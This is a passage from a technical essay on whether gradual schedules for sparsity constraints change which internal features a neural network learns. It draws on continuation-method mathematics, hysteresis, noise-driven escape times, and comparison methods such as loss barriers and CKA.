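# Annealing schedules and the path dependence of learned internal features

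## Background: features, constraints and the route a training run takes

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects the next, in many small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of error. Engineers often add a constraint, such as a cap on the number of nonzero weights, a penalty on activity, or a restriction on which examples the network sees. The constraint can apply at full strength from the first step or change in strength during training. A schedule specifies the strength at each point in training. Annealing, a term borrowed from the slow cooling of metal, means changing the strength gradually.

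People usually choose schedules to improve accuracy or keep training stable. Schedules might also be useful in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what algorithm a trained network runs by examining its parts. If the schedule affects which parts a network develops, a well-chosen schedule might produce a network that people can understand.

### Features, neurons and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found a family of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. These neurons fire on curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each covers a different orientation. The researchers tested this interpretation in seven ways. One was to set the weights by hand to detect curves, which produced neurons that behaved much like the originals.

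A neuron that responds to one feature, as these do, is monosemantic. The same network also contains a neuron that fires on cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A neuron like this, which responds to several visually unrelated things, is polysemantic. Olah and colleagues explain that this is a problem because, when a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

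A feature can sit in a single neuron or lie along a direction, meaning a fixed weighted combination of many neurons. Researchers have not settled on a definition of a feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three in *Toy Models of Superposition* and committed to none. The first, any function of the input, is too loose because "cat plus car" then counts as much as "cat". The second, any property that people understand, is too narrow because a network that predicts protein folding may depend on some chemical structure that nobody has yet described. They leaned towards the third, any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, still called satisfying formal definitions elusive. The second definition would mislead a study of schedules, because a schedule that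 produced features that nobody understood would seem to have produced none.

One explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case. Two features, f₁ and f₂, are each present (1) or absent (0), independently, with probability p. The network stores both in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h means that the first feature is present, and a negative h means that the second is. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel and h is 0, just as it is when neither is present. With p = 0.05, that happens on one input in 400. If the network used the number for the first feature alone, it would miss the second on one input in 20. The scheme needs a read-out that handles positive and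 negative values separately, because a purely linear one recovers half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

Small trained networks do learn arrangements of this kind. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were common, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in opposed pairs like the one above. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

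A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition, though. If two neurons carry one feature each and the two feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features. Shi and colleagues point out that the directions are still at right angles and no information is lost. Two networks can therefore have the same features but differ in how easy their neurons are to interpret.

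A circuit is a small set of components and connections that suffices for one behaviour. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on Python code. They traced how one model closes a string. Python accepts single or double quotation marks, and the closing mark must match the opening one. In an early layer, one neuron is active at an opening quote of either kind, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A later attention head, a part that moves information between positions in the text, uses the first signal to locate the opening quote and copies the second to where the string ends. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

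A circuit is faithful if it computes the behaviour the way the full network does. A circuit of this size could in principle give the right answers by a different method.

### Sparse weights, sparse activations and schedules

Most of the constraints that matter for inspection push weights or activations to zero. Weight sparsity means most weights are zero, so each neuron has few connections to trace. Activation sparsity means most neurons are inactive on any one input. Neither kind guarantees the other, since a neuron with three incoming connections may fire on every input, and a neuron connected to everything may fire on one input in a million. The sparsest networks of Gao and colleagues have about one nonzero weight in 1,000 but allow one nonzero activation in four. Both kinds differ from the rarity of a feature in the data, which Elhage and colleagues also call sparsity.

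The L0 of a set of numbers is the count of nonzero entries, and the L1 is the sum of the absolute values. For the set 3, 0, −1, the L0 is 2 and the L1 is 4. Shrinking a weight slightly does not change L0, so gradient descent, which follows small changes downhill, cannot minimise it. Engineers therefore penalise L1, or limit L0 directly by magnitude pruning, which sets the weights of smallest absolute value to zero.

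A schedule for a weight budget might allow all weights at the start, lower the fraction steadily to one in 1,000 by the middle of training, and then hold it there. This is a tightening schedule, since it ends with the constraint at its strongest. Gao and colleagues used one, lowering L0 from fully dense to the target during training. A releasing schedule ends with the constraint gone, as when an L1 penalty applies for the first 100 steps and then drops to zero.

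A tightening schedule guarantees that the finished network satisfies the constraint, but it can affect which weights and features survive. A releasing schedule eventually removes the constraint, so nothing then holds the early structure in place, and further training may undo it. If a difference does last, it can't be due to a final constraint, because training ends without one.

### Changing the objective and changing the route

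The question is whether two training runs end with different features if they share their architecture, data, amount of computation and final constraint, and differ only in the schedule by which the constraint reached its final value. If the features do differ, one set may also be easier to inspect than the other.

A line of algebra separates this from a question that resembles it. Let w stand for all the weights and L(w) for the loss. Let R(w) be the quantity under constraint, say the L1 of the weights, and λ(t) the strength of the constraint at time t. At each moment, training lowers

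L(w) + λ(t) · R(w).

If training ends at time T, the final objective is L(w) + λ(T) · R(w). Its minima depend on λ(T) and not on earlier values of λ(t), so the earlier schedule can affect only which basin the weights end up in. A basin is the region from which gradient descent reaches the same minimum.

The effects of a training objective are easy to mistake for the effects of the schedule. Gao and colleagues found that making the weights sparser yields smaller circuits and worse prediction. This result concerns the final level of the constraint. Their sparse networks were annealed and their dense ones were not, but the two also ended under different constraints, so comparing them cannot show whether annealing had any effect.

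The route a training run takes can affect the learned features only if the final objective has several solutions that perform well but differ internally. There is good reason to think this happens. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) showed that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Random starting weights sometimes assign two features to one neuron, and training then strengthens the overlap. The paper also identifies regularisation as a cause, and this includes penalties meant to encourage sparsity, so applying a sparsity penalty early does not necessarily help neurons represent single features.

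*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, an evolutionary search with no fixed target, and the other from ordinary gradient descent towards the finished image. The evolved network built the picture from reusable parts, while the other split single concepts into redundant, tangled pieces. Networks with identical output can therefore differ internally. This is weaker evidence about schedules, because the search method differed as well as the route.

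### Path dependence

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) defines path dependence as how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of the training process and its dynamics. The paper lists internal representations, as well as behaviour, among the things that might vary. For schedules, a narrower definition is enough: training is path dependent when two runs with the same final objective and constraint end with different networks because they took different routes.

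If path dependence is high, early interventions have large effects, because circuits that form early persist, and a feature learned first can remove the need for another that would have done the same job. Researchers can then learn a lot about the finished network by inspecting it halfway through training. The choice of schedule could strongly affect which features the network learns, but so could small unplanned differences in procedure, which Hebbar and Hubinger describe as a problem for laboratories that try to copy one another.

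If path dependence is low, the features a model ends up with depend only on the final objective. Later circuits replace the early ones, and runs that start differently end with much the same features. A schedule might still make training faster or more stable, but getting different features would require changing the final constraint.

Hebbar and Hubinger stayed mostly agnostic about which picture is right and suspected that the term "path dependence" covers several separate properties. One of these bears directly on releasing schedules. If trained networks fall into a few distinct types, each stable under small disturbances, the effect of a weak early constraint would fade almost entirely, while a strong enough constraint would move the network into another type, where it would stay after the constraint ended. Halving the strength of an early constraint could then remove its lasting effect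 entirely.

In the comments under the post, one commenter expected basically no path dependence in most current architectures because results replicate so well. The reply was a toy demonstration in which a two-layer network, 500 neurons wide, learns to separate points on a plane. Training with an L1 penalty gives a different boundary between the classes than training without one. Applying the penalty for about 100 steps and then removing it leaves a boundary that persists for at least 5,000 steps. This releasing schedule has a lasting effect on the toy network's outputs, but the demonstration did not examine the network's features.

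The same commenter also argued that agreement between repeated runs does not show that the route is irrelevant. Suppose that all but one in 10¹⁵ random starts lead to the same kind of network. Repeated runs would agree every time, yet a simple deliberate intervention, such as those 100 steps of L1 penalty, might reliably produce the rare outcome. A reply accepted this but preferred to reserve "path dependence" for variation that arises without deliberate steering. Designing a schedule is a form of deliberate steering, so close agreement between random seeds does not prove that a schedule will fail.

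Another reply offered a compromise, as an opinion with little evidence, that path dependence may be low for the loss and moderate to high for particular representations and behaviours. This would reconcile much of the disagreement, since two runs could reach equal accuracy, and so appear to replicate each other, while storing information differently. Against this view, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda noted that induction heads, attention heads that continue repeated patterns, form suddenly and at about the same point in training across many model sizes. Robert Kirk doubted that one answer holds for all training processes, and Hubinger agreed, adding that the degree of path dependence is itself something to intervene on. Kirk's view seems the safest starting point, and it means that a result from one training set-up does not settle the question for another.

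### What "easier to inspect" means

An inspectable network, for present purposes, has three properties, and they can come apart.

It uses few components per behaviour. The string-closing circuit is a good case, partly because its four main components also have few connections to the rest of the network. They have 41, of which the circuit uses 9. Gao and colleagues also traced a circuit for counting nested brackets. It uses only six channels, but those channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubted that anyone could trace the circuit without knowing the task beforehand. They call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability".

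Each of its components also has a single meaning. Even a tiny circuit can consist of neurons that have other functions elsewhere, and explaining that circuit leaves most of what those neurons do unexplained.

Third, explanations of it predict what it will do on new inputs. This is the most demanding of the three requirements, and several definitions in the field share it. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network partly as the ability to predict its behaviour from knowledge of its mechanisms, even on arbitrary inputs. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) requires a mechanistic explanation to identify specific parts that fit together into a circuit, to be predictive on new examples, and to be testable by intervention. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features on six levels, the highest of which is for accounts that predict the results of changes they were not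 fitted to.

The bracket circuit provides an example of such a prediction. The network determines whether a Python list closes with one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, and this average gets diluted as the text grows. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a long enough nested list would cause the network to wrongly close with a single bracket. This happened in both the full network and the extracted circuit.

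An explanation of part of a network can fit the text it was based on and still fail on new text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) had a language model write short descriptions of when a single weight matters. In a dense network trained on simple stories, 13.2% of the sampled weights had a description that fitted the text it came from, but only 1.5% had one that held up reliably on text the language model had not seen.

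## Working out in advance whether the route can matter

If no single answer about path dependence holds for every training process, a designer needs a way to tell which kind of process they have. The mathematics of continuation methods partly meets this need. A continuation method solves an easy version of a hard problem, then follows the solution as the problem gradually changes into the hard one. Annealing a constraint is a continuation method in this sense, even if the designer did not intend it as one, and so is a curriculum that orders the data from easy to hard.

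### Following a minimum as the objective changes

Write F(θ, λ) for the objective at constraint strength λ, which for a penalty is L(θ) + λR(θ) as before, with θ now standing for the weights. The formal statement by Mobahi and Fisher (2015), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Optimization by Gaussian Continuation*, has three conditions. At one end, F is the objective that one really wants to minimise. At the other end it is strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, so the solution there is easy to find. In between it changes smoothly. The solver starts from the easy minimum, changes λ a little, descends to the nearest minimum of the new objective, and repeats. If all goes well it traces a path θ(λ) on which the gradient is always zero:

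∇F(θ(λ), λ) = 0.

Differentiating this with respect to λ shows how fast the solution moves:

dθ/dλ = −H⁻¹ · ∂(∇F)/∂λ.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the objective curves in each direction. For a penalty, the last factor is ∇R. The solution moves much further in directions where the objective is nearly flat than in directions where it curves sharply.

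The equation makes sense only if H has an inverse, which requires that no direction have zero curvature. If H is invertible at a solution, the implicit function theorem guarantees that every nearby λ has exactly one nearby solution, which moves smoothly as λ changes. The constraint is therefore reversible over any range of λ where H stays invertible along the solution, so raising λ slowly and then lowering it again returns the weights to where they were.

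The theorem is local, however. Another minimum may exist far away, with its own smooth path, and a run that began on that path would end on it. Mobahi and Fisher assume that the path exists, though they note that in general it need not exist or be unique.

### A convex objective: every schedule ends at the same place

Take a single weight x, a loss that is lowest at x = 2, and an L1 penalty:

F(x, λ) = ½(x − 2)² + λ|x|.

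The minimum is at x = 2 − λ for λ between 0 and 2, and at 0 for any larger λ. Suppose λ must finish at 0.5. A tightening schedule that raises λ from 0 moves x from 2 down to 1.5. A schedule that begins at λ = 3 holds x at 0 until λ has fallen to 2, after which x grows to 1.5. Any other schedule also ends at 1.5, because F is strictly convex and has only one minimum for each λ. (The kink in |x| puts x = 0 outside the implicit function theorem, but convexity is enough here.)

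The run still needs time to settle. The curvature here is 1, so once λ stops changing, gradient descent shrinks the remaining error to under 1% of its size in five units of time, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. A schedule that reaches its final value on the last step may seem to have had an effect only because the run hasn't finished settling.

The result also fails if x cannot leave 0 once it gets there, for example because an engineer deletes it at that point. The schedule that begins at λ = 3 then leaves x at 0, with a final objective of 2 instead of 0.875. Deletion adds a constraint that only one schedule triggers, so the two runs no longer finish under the same conditions.

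### A non-convex objective: folds and hysteresis

Now take

F(x, λ) = x⁴/4 − x²/2 − λx.

At λ = 0 this objective has two minima, at x = −1 and x = +1, with a hump between them at x = 0. A positive λ tilts the objective to the right and a negative λ to the left.

At λ = +1 there is only one minimum, at about x = 1.32, so the starting weight makes no difference. As λ falls to 0, the minimum slides to x = +1. If λ instead begins at −1 and rises to 0, the run ends at x = −1. Both runs end with the same objective at the same value, −1/4. If the two solutions stood for different sets of features, nobody could tell the runs apart from the loss.

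Stationary points satisfy x³ − x = λ, and the Hessian there is 3x² − 1, which is zero at x = ±1/√3 ≈ ±0.577. Substituting these values into the first equation gives |λ| = 2/(3√3) ≈ 0.385. There are two minima when |λ| is below this value and only one otherwise.

A run in the left-hand well stays there as λ rises to 0.385, where the left-hand minimum meets the hump and both disappear in what is called a fold. The run then slides from −0.577 to 1.155, in the right-hand well. Lowering λ again does not bring it back until λ falls below −0.385, where the right-hand minimum disappears. This dependence on past values of the constraint is called hysteresis, and it is also why a piece of iron can stay magnetised after the magnet is removed.

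For releasing schedules, which apply a bias and later remove it, the fold sets how strong the bias must be to have a lasting effect. If x starts at −1 and a bias of λ = 0.25 is applied for any length of time, x returns to −1 once the bias is removed. A bias of 0.5 moves x to +1 permanently.

The bias's duration matters as well as its strength. At λ = 0.5, gradient descent takes about 5 units of time to carry x from −1 past the hump at 0. If the bias ends sooner, x slides back. At λ = 0.39, just above the fold, crossing takes about 31 units because the objective is almost level where the minimum used to be.

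As a run approaches a fold, equal increases in the constraint move the weight by larger and larger amounts, which gives some warning. In this example dx/dλ = 1/(3x² − 1), which rises from 0.5 at x = −1 to 12.5 at x = −0.6, just before the left-hand minimum vanishes.

Paths can also split. Suppose the middle term has a coefficient a, so that the objective is x⁴/4 − ax²/2 − λx, and a rises from −1 to 1 while λ stays at 0. The only minimum is at x = 0 until a reaches 0, when the curvature there vanishes. As a rises further, two minima emerge at ±√a. Because the objective is symmetric, a slight bias at this branch point decides which minimum the run follows. A bias of only λ = 0.01 while a passes through 0 sends x to the right, where it stays after the bias ends. Once a has reached 1, moving x to the other minimum takes a bias of 0.385, about 38 times as large. A weak constraint can therefore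 determine the outcome at one point in training and have no effect on it at another.

### How noise erases the route

Training is noisy, because each step estimates the gradient from a small random batch of data. The usual mathematical model is a particle that rolls downhill while random kicks push it about. The strength of the kicks is the temperature, T. Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, reviews the formula for the average time that such a particle takes to leave one minimum for another. For a one-dimensional landscape V and weak noise, the mean escape time is approximately

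2π / √(V″(minimum) · |V″(top)|) · exp(barrier / T).

The barrier is the height of the hump above the minimum. For the double well at λ = 0, the barrier is 0.25, the two curvatures are 2 and −1, and the factor in front of the exponential is about 4.4. At T = 0.05 the exponential is about 150, so the escape time is about 660 units. At T = 0.02 the exponential is about 270,000, and the escape time is about 1.2 million units.

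A run that spends 10,000 units at T = 0.05 would cross the hump about 15 times, so its final position would not depend on the side from which λ approached zero. The same run at T = 0.02 has less than a 1% chance of crossing even once. The final position therefore depends on the route unless the schedule is both slow and noisy. Comparing the time a schedule spends at each noise level with the escape time at that level predicts whether the route will matter.

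Runs can end in different wells even when the route no longer affects the outcome. At T = 0.05 the particle divides its time equally between the two wells, and if the temperature then drops, it is equally likely to freeze into either, so where it ends up depends on the random seed rather than the schedule. In Berglund's account the long-run density is proportional to exp(−V/T), so at T = 0.05 an extra depth of 0.1 would favour the deeper of two similarly shaped wells by about 7 to 1.

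Noise also allows a weaker constraint to move runs into the right-hand well. A bias of λ = 0.2 is about half the fold value, but it lowers the barrier out of the left-hand well from 0.25 to about 0.08. At T = 0.02 the escape time falls from 1.2 million units to about 350, while the barrier in the other direction rises to 0.48. A few thousand units of this bias would move nearly every run to the right. Removing the bias restores the barrier of 0.25 and traps them there. The 0.385 from the noiseless calculation is therefore an upper limit on the strength needed, provided the bias lasts long enough.

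The escape formula fails near folds and branch points, where one of the curvatures is zero. Berglund and Gentz (2008) point out in *The Eyring–Kramers law for potentials with nonquadratic saddles* that it would predict an escape time of zero or infinity there. They derived a replacement for the symmetric pitchfork, the type of branch point described above.

In neural networks, the noise level depends on settings that engineers already adjust. Sato and Iiduka (2023) showed in *Using Stochastic Gradient Descent to Smooth Nonconvex Functions* that training on random batches in effect smooths the loss. When the noise has finite variance, the amount of smoothing is proportional to the learning rate and inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so halving the learning rate reduces the smoothing as much as quadrupling the batch size. A decaying learning rate therefore anneals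 the noise, even if the constraint under study never changes.

### What the theorems guarantee

Most annealing theory concerns whether a schedule reaches a low value of the objective. The main theorems don't establish which of several equally low solutions it reaches.

The best-known results are about simulated annealing, a search through a finite set of states. The search always accepts a downhill move and accepts an uphill one with probability exp(−rise/T), while T falls towards zero. Geman and Geman proved in 1984 that the search converges to the lowest states if T falls as c/log t and the constant c is large enough. Hajek (1985), in *A Tutorial Survey of Theory and Applications of Simulated Annealing*, gives the exact condition. If d* is the depth of the deepest local minimum that is not a global one, the search converges if and only if the sum of exp(−d*/T) over all steps is infinite.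 For logarithmic cooling, this means that c must be at least d*. The theorem assumes that the search can get from any state to any other, and that if it can get from one state to another without climbing above some height, it can also return without climbing above that height.

Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis (1992), in *Simulated Annealing*, explain the condition in terms of repeated escape attempts. Each attempt from depth d* succeeds with probability of about exp(−d*/T). If those probabilities add up to infinity, escapes continue indefinitely, but this requires very slow cooling. With c = 0.25, logarithmic cooling reaches T = 0.02 at about step 270,000, the same number as the exponential factor in the escape calculation.

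Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis point out that the constants in such results are often larger than the number of states, so the analysis cannot even establish that simulated annealing beats trying every state in turn. They also knew of no convincing theoretical argument for lowering the temperature rather than keeping it constant. But when researchers compared three cooling schedules experimentally on the problem of dividing a graph into two parts, solution quality differed by as much as 10%.

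Both minima of the double well are global, so d* is zero and any cooling schedule, even an abrupt one, satisfies Hajek's condition. The condition guarantees that the search ends at either −1 or +1.

Graduated optimisation smooths the objective instead of adding heat. Blake and Zisserman introduced it to machine vision in 1987 as graduated non-convexity. The solver replaces the objective at each point with its average over the surrounding region, which removes small dips, and then shrinks the region step by step. In *On Graduated Optimization for Stochastic Non-Convex Problems* (2014), Hazan, Levy and Shalev-Shwartz still knew of no stated conditions under which the method reached a global optimum.

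Mobahi and Fisher analysed the version that averages with a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, weighting. If f is the original objective and x̂ is the point where the method ends, then

f(x̂) ≤ w₁f† + w₂√α.

Here f† is the minimum of the smoothed objective at the start, and w₁ and w₂ are positive numbers that do not depend on f. The quantity α, which they call the optimisation complexity, is larger when f has more fine-scale variation. The bound is useful because it can be calculated for some objectives without running the method. It limits how high the final value can be, but does not locate x̂. Hazan and colleagues add that the error it allows does not shrink to zero, and that the analysis assumes the smoothing can be done, though this takes a great deal of computation in high dimensions.

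Their own theorem does reach the global minimum, for a restricted family of functions that they call σ-nice. Suppose the solver averages f over a ball of radius δ. The function is σ-nice if two things hold for every δ:

- Halving δ moves the minimum by no more than δ/2.
- Within a distance of 3δ from the minimum, the averaged function is strongly convex, with curvature of at least σ.

Each minimum is then a good starting point for finding the next. If f also has bounded slope, the algorithm will with high probability come within ε of the lowest possible value in a number of steps that grows roughly as 1/(σ²ε²).

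The double well is not σ-nice for any positive σ. Averaging it over a distance δ gives x⁴/4 − (1 − δ²)x²/2 plus a constant. This is the branching objective from earlier with a = 1 − δ², so shrinking δ through 1 takes the run through the branch point, where the curvature is zero. Smoothing makes the problem easy by merging the two solutions, but it doesn't help when they separate again.

Later theorems cover more functions but have weaker conclusions. Li, Wu and Zhang (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Viewpoint of Graduated Optimization*, dropped the niceness condition. They proved that if the solver comes ever closer to the global minimum of each smoothed problem, its solutions approach the set of global minima of the original. The solutions are guaranteed to approach a particular point only if there is just one global minimum. Iwakiri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Single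 Loop Gaussian Homotopy Method for Non-convex Optimization*, updated the weights and the amount of smoothing together, and guaranteed only a stationary point, where the gradient is close to zero. This guarantee holds however quickly the smoothing shrinks, though the number of steps needed can change.

Recent work on Gaussian homotopy (continuation by Gaussian smoothing) has focused on choosing a better path. Gal, Wu Fung and Haber (2026), in *Probabilistic Gaussian Homotopy*, object that ordinary smoothing lets good and poor basins influence the direction of descent equally. Their method weights each nearby point by exp(−f/λ), where λ is here a temperature, so that low-lying regions dominate. This should help a run find the deeper of two basins, but it cannot break an exact tie, because the two wells of a symmetric objective receive the same weight.

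In *Gaussian Homotopy Optimization with Predictor–Corrector Path Tracking and Deterministic Sampling*, Luo, Walker and Hanebeck study how to choose the steps along the path. They use the equation for dθ/dλ, with the width of the smoothing in place of λ, to predict where the minimum will go next, and then correct the prediction with a few steps of a local solver. They warn that a fixed schedule can lose the path and end at the wrong stationary point if it reduces the smoothing too quickly. Their schedule takes steps of equal length along the path, so the smoothing changes slowly where the solution moves fast. An annealed constraint could do the same by raising λ more slowly whenever the weights begin to move more for each increase in λ. However, the experiments used standard test functions of two variables, and they acknowledge that computing and inverting the Hessian scales poorly.

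### From one weight to a network

*Training Recurrent Neural Networks by Diffusion* (2016) offers the most direct support for the idea that the route matters in general. It notes that any objective has infinitely many possible easy versions and infinitely many ways to get from each of them to the original, and that the quality of the final solution depends critically on the choice. That claim is about quality, but studying features requires knowing what happens among solutions of equal quality, and the double well is a better guide to that than any of the theorems.

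Deep networks also break the assumptions. An annealed weight budget starts from a dense network, whose loss isn't convex, so there is no unique starting solution and the random seed influences the path from the first step. Iwakiri and colleagues say that σ-nice functions are a small subset of non-convex functions, and that it is hard to check whether a function is σ-nice. Hazan and colleagues found that graduated optimisation sped up convergence in a network that recognises handwritten digits, which is encouraging for the method but has no bearing on the features learned.

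A more basic difficulty is that the Hessian of a network is often not invertible anywhere along the path. Many networks use units whose output is their total input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling all the weights into such a unit and halving all the weights out of it leaves the network's function unchanged. Minima of the loss therefore lie along valleys of equal height instead of at isolated points. The implicit function theorem does not determine where in a valley the weights will end up. Even a weak constraint can move them along it, because there is no barrier, so path dependence of this kind can arise without a fold.

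If the final objective is strictly convex, the schedule cannot affect the solution once training has converged. This covers some small but common cases, such as fitting a linear read-out to a frozen network's features with an L2 penalty (a penalty on the sum of squared weights). If the schedule appears to change the solution in such a case, that is a sign that training hasn't finished.

One can test a full network for hysteresis by slowly raising the constraint on a trained model to its planned maximum, lowering it at the same rate, and comparing the features before and after. Because weights drift anyway, a second copy should train for the same number of steps with the constraint held constant. If the first copy changes no more than the second, the constraint has probably not crossed a fold, and a releasing schedule of that strength is unlikely to have a lasting effect on a network at that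 stage of training. The result may not apply to earlier stages, when the branch point example suggests that a much weaker constraint might be enough to have a lasting effect.

Barriers are harder to measure. In Berglund's definition, the barrier between two minima is the height of the lowest pass between them, so any single route gives only an upper limit. If the loss stays low along a straight line between the weights of two trained networks, noise could carry one into the other. A high ridge on that line doesn't prove that the barrier is high, because a curved route may go around it. Converting a barrier into an escape time is harder still, because the noise in a real network differs from one direction to another and no single temperature describes it.

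The one-weight model makes a testable prediction about order. Suppose a releasing schedule has put x in the right-hand well. If the bias ends while T is still 0.05, its effect disappears within a few thousand units of time. If T falls to 0.02 first, the effect outlasts any run of ordinary length. A designer who wants an early constraint to have a lasting effect should therefore lower the learning rate before releasing the constraint.

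## Designing a comparison that isolates the schedule

Testing a prediction like this requires comparing networks trained under different schedules. Networks trained under the same schedule also differ from one another, so the experiment has to show that the schedule caused the observed differences.

### What to hold fixed

Runs under both schedules should use the same architecture, data, number of training steps and final constraint, and should hold that constraint long enough for the weights to settle. Weight decay, a common L2 penalty, counts as part of the final constraint even if nobody is studying it.

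A learning rate that suits a gradual schedule may be too high for an abrupt one, so using the same rate for both can make one schedule look bad merely because nobody tuned the rate for it. Each schedule should get the same number of tuning runs over the same range of rates. The experimenter should choose each schedule's rate by the loss on held-out data, not by how interpretable the networks look. However, the learning rate sets the noise level, which can affect which basin the network settles in, so tuning the rates separately adds a second difference between the schedules. Comparing the schedules at one shared rate as well shows whether the effect depends on that difference.

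If one schedule includes further training after pruning, the experiment also needs a dense control, which is a network that gets the same extra training but no sparsity. Some work on pruned vision transformers includes this control.

### Comparing the schedules with seed variation

Starting both schedules from the same weights does not remove chance differences. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of image classifiers from the same starting weights on the same data in the same order. Changing a single weight in one copy at the start reliably sent the two to different basins. Small changes made only 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect. A wider, shallower network and a slower initial rise in the learning rate reduced this sensitivity but did not eliminate it.

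Changing the schedule from the first step also disturbs the weights early in training. Two runs from the same seed would therefore probably diverge even if both schedules were equally good at producing every kind of feature. The experimenter needs several seeds per schedule and should check whether results differ more between schedules than between seeds.

In an invented example, an experimenter trains five networks with a gradual schedule and five with an abrupt one, then counts the nodes in each network's string-closing circuit. The table gives two possible sets of results.

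| | Gradual schedule | Abrupt schedule | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small seed variation | 38, 41, 44, 45, 52 | 47, 49, 54, 55, 60 | 44 and 53 |
| Large seed variation | 30, 38, 39, 52, 61 | 35, 44, 48, 66, 72 | 44 and 53 |

The gap is nine nodes in both cases. If the schedule had no effect, the labels "gradual" and "abrupt" would be arbitrary, and all 252 ways of dividing the ten networks into two groups of five would be equally likely. With small seed variation, only 10 of these divisions (4%) give a gap of nine or more in either direction, which is reasonable evidence that the schedule matters. With large seed variation, 82 of them (33%) do, so the gap could easily be chance. An experimenter who trained only one network per schedule might have compared the 61 with the 35 and concluded that gradual schedules make circuits larger.

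The sample size is the number of networks. Measuring ten circuits in one network does not give ten independent results.

Some measures compare two networks instead of scoring one. With two schedules and five networks trained on each, 20 pairs of networks share a schedule and 25 do not. If the pairs with different schedules are no less similar than the pairs that share one, the experiment has found no effect of the schedule. Because each network appears in several pairs, a permutation test should shuffle the schedule labels across networks, not across pairs.

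### The loss barrier, and when a run commits to a basin

One such measure is the barrier on the straight line between the weights of two trained networks. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, define it as

barrier = max over α of E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − ½[E(W₁) + E(W₂)].

W₁ and W₂ are the two sets of weights, E is the error rate, and α runs from 0 to 1. If the barrier is close to zero, the networks are linearly mode connected, and researchers usually treat them as being in the same basin.

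Frankle and colleagues used the barrier to find when a run's final basin becomes fixed. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different random data order. They measured the error at 30 points along the line between the copies and counted the network as stable if the barrier was below 2%. A small digit classifier was stable from the start. Among larger image classifiers, VGG-16 became stable after 1.5% of training, ResNet-20 after 3%, and ResNet-50 after 20%. The results for VGG-16 and ResNet-20 were the same when the copies trained for the full number of steps after the split, so the shorter training time after later splits does not explain their stability.

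This test can help a designer decide when an early constraint needs to act. Before the commitment point, even data order can change the basin, so a weak constraint may be enough. After it, the constraint has to disturb training more than data order does. Kwok and colleagues found that halfway through training, only very large changes, about 10% of the scale of the initial weights, still produced a barrier.

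A high barrier does not prove that two networks have different features. Renumbering a network's neurons leaves its function unchanged but can create a barrier between it and the original. Kwok and colleagues tried to undo any renumbering before they measured, and the barriers did not fall, which suggests that their networks did differ. Sparse networks are harder to compare because if two of them keep different weights, their average can have twice as many nonzero weights as either, and most of the line between them then violates the sparsity constraint. A low barrier doesn't prove that the features are identical either, since linearly connected networks can still differ in their activations.

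### Comparing activations

The most common measure of similarity between activations is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X and Y hold the activations of two networks on the same inputs, with one row per input and one column per neuron, after subtracting each column's mean. The linear version, as Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) give it in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, is

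CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating the activations or multiplying them all by one number does not change it. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this property because the order of a network's neurons is arbitrary, and reordering is a kind of rotation.

CKA's invariance to rotation is a serious limitation for a study of inspectability. A 45-degree rotation can make two monosemantic neurons polysemantic while the CKA score stays at exactly 1.

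CKA can also be low when two networks have identical features. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, derived the score for two networks that store the same n features in m neurons but arrange them in unrelated ways. If m is much smaller than n, the score is about m/n. With 1,000 features in 100 neurons it is about 0.09, even if all the features can be fully recovered from both networks. In their simulations, some pairs of networks that shared only part of their features scored higher than pairs that shared all of them, because the pairs that shared all of them were more compressed. The derivation assumes uncorrelated features of equal variance. A sparsity schedule may well change how much superposition a network uses, and CKA would then fall even if the set of features stayed the same.

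Duplicating neurons has a similar effect. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplication alone can push CKA towards zero for networks that compute the same function. Suppose two networks represent the same two independent features. One has 100 neurons for the first feature and one for the second, while the other has the reverse. Their CKA is 0.02.

Two further problems come from the choice of inputs:

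- Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that moving the activations for a single input far enough can make the score collapse, even if later layers ignore the direction of the move.
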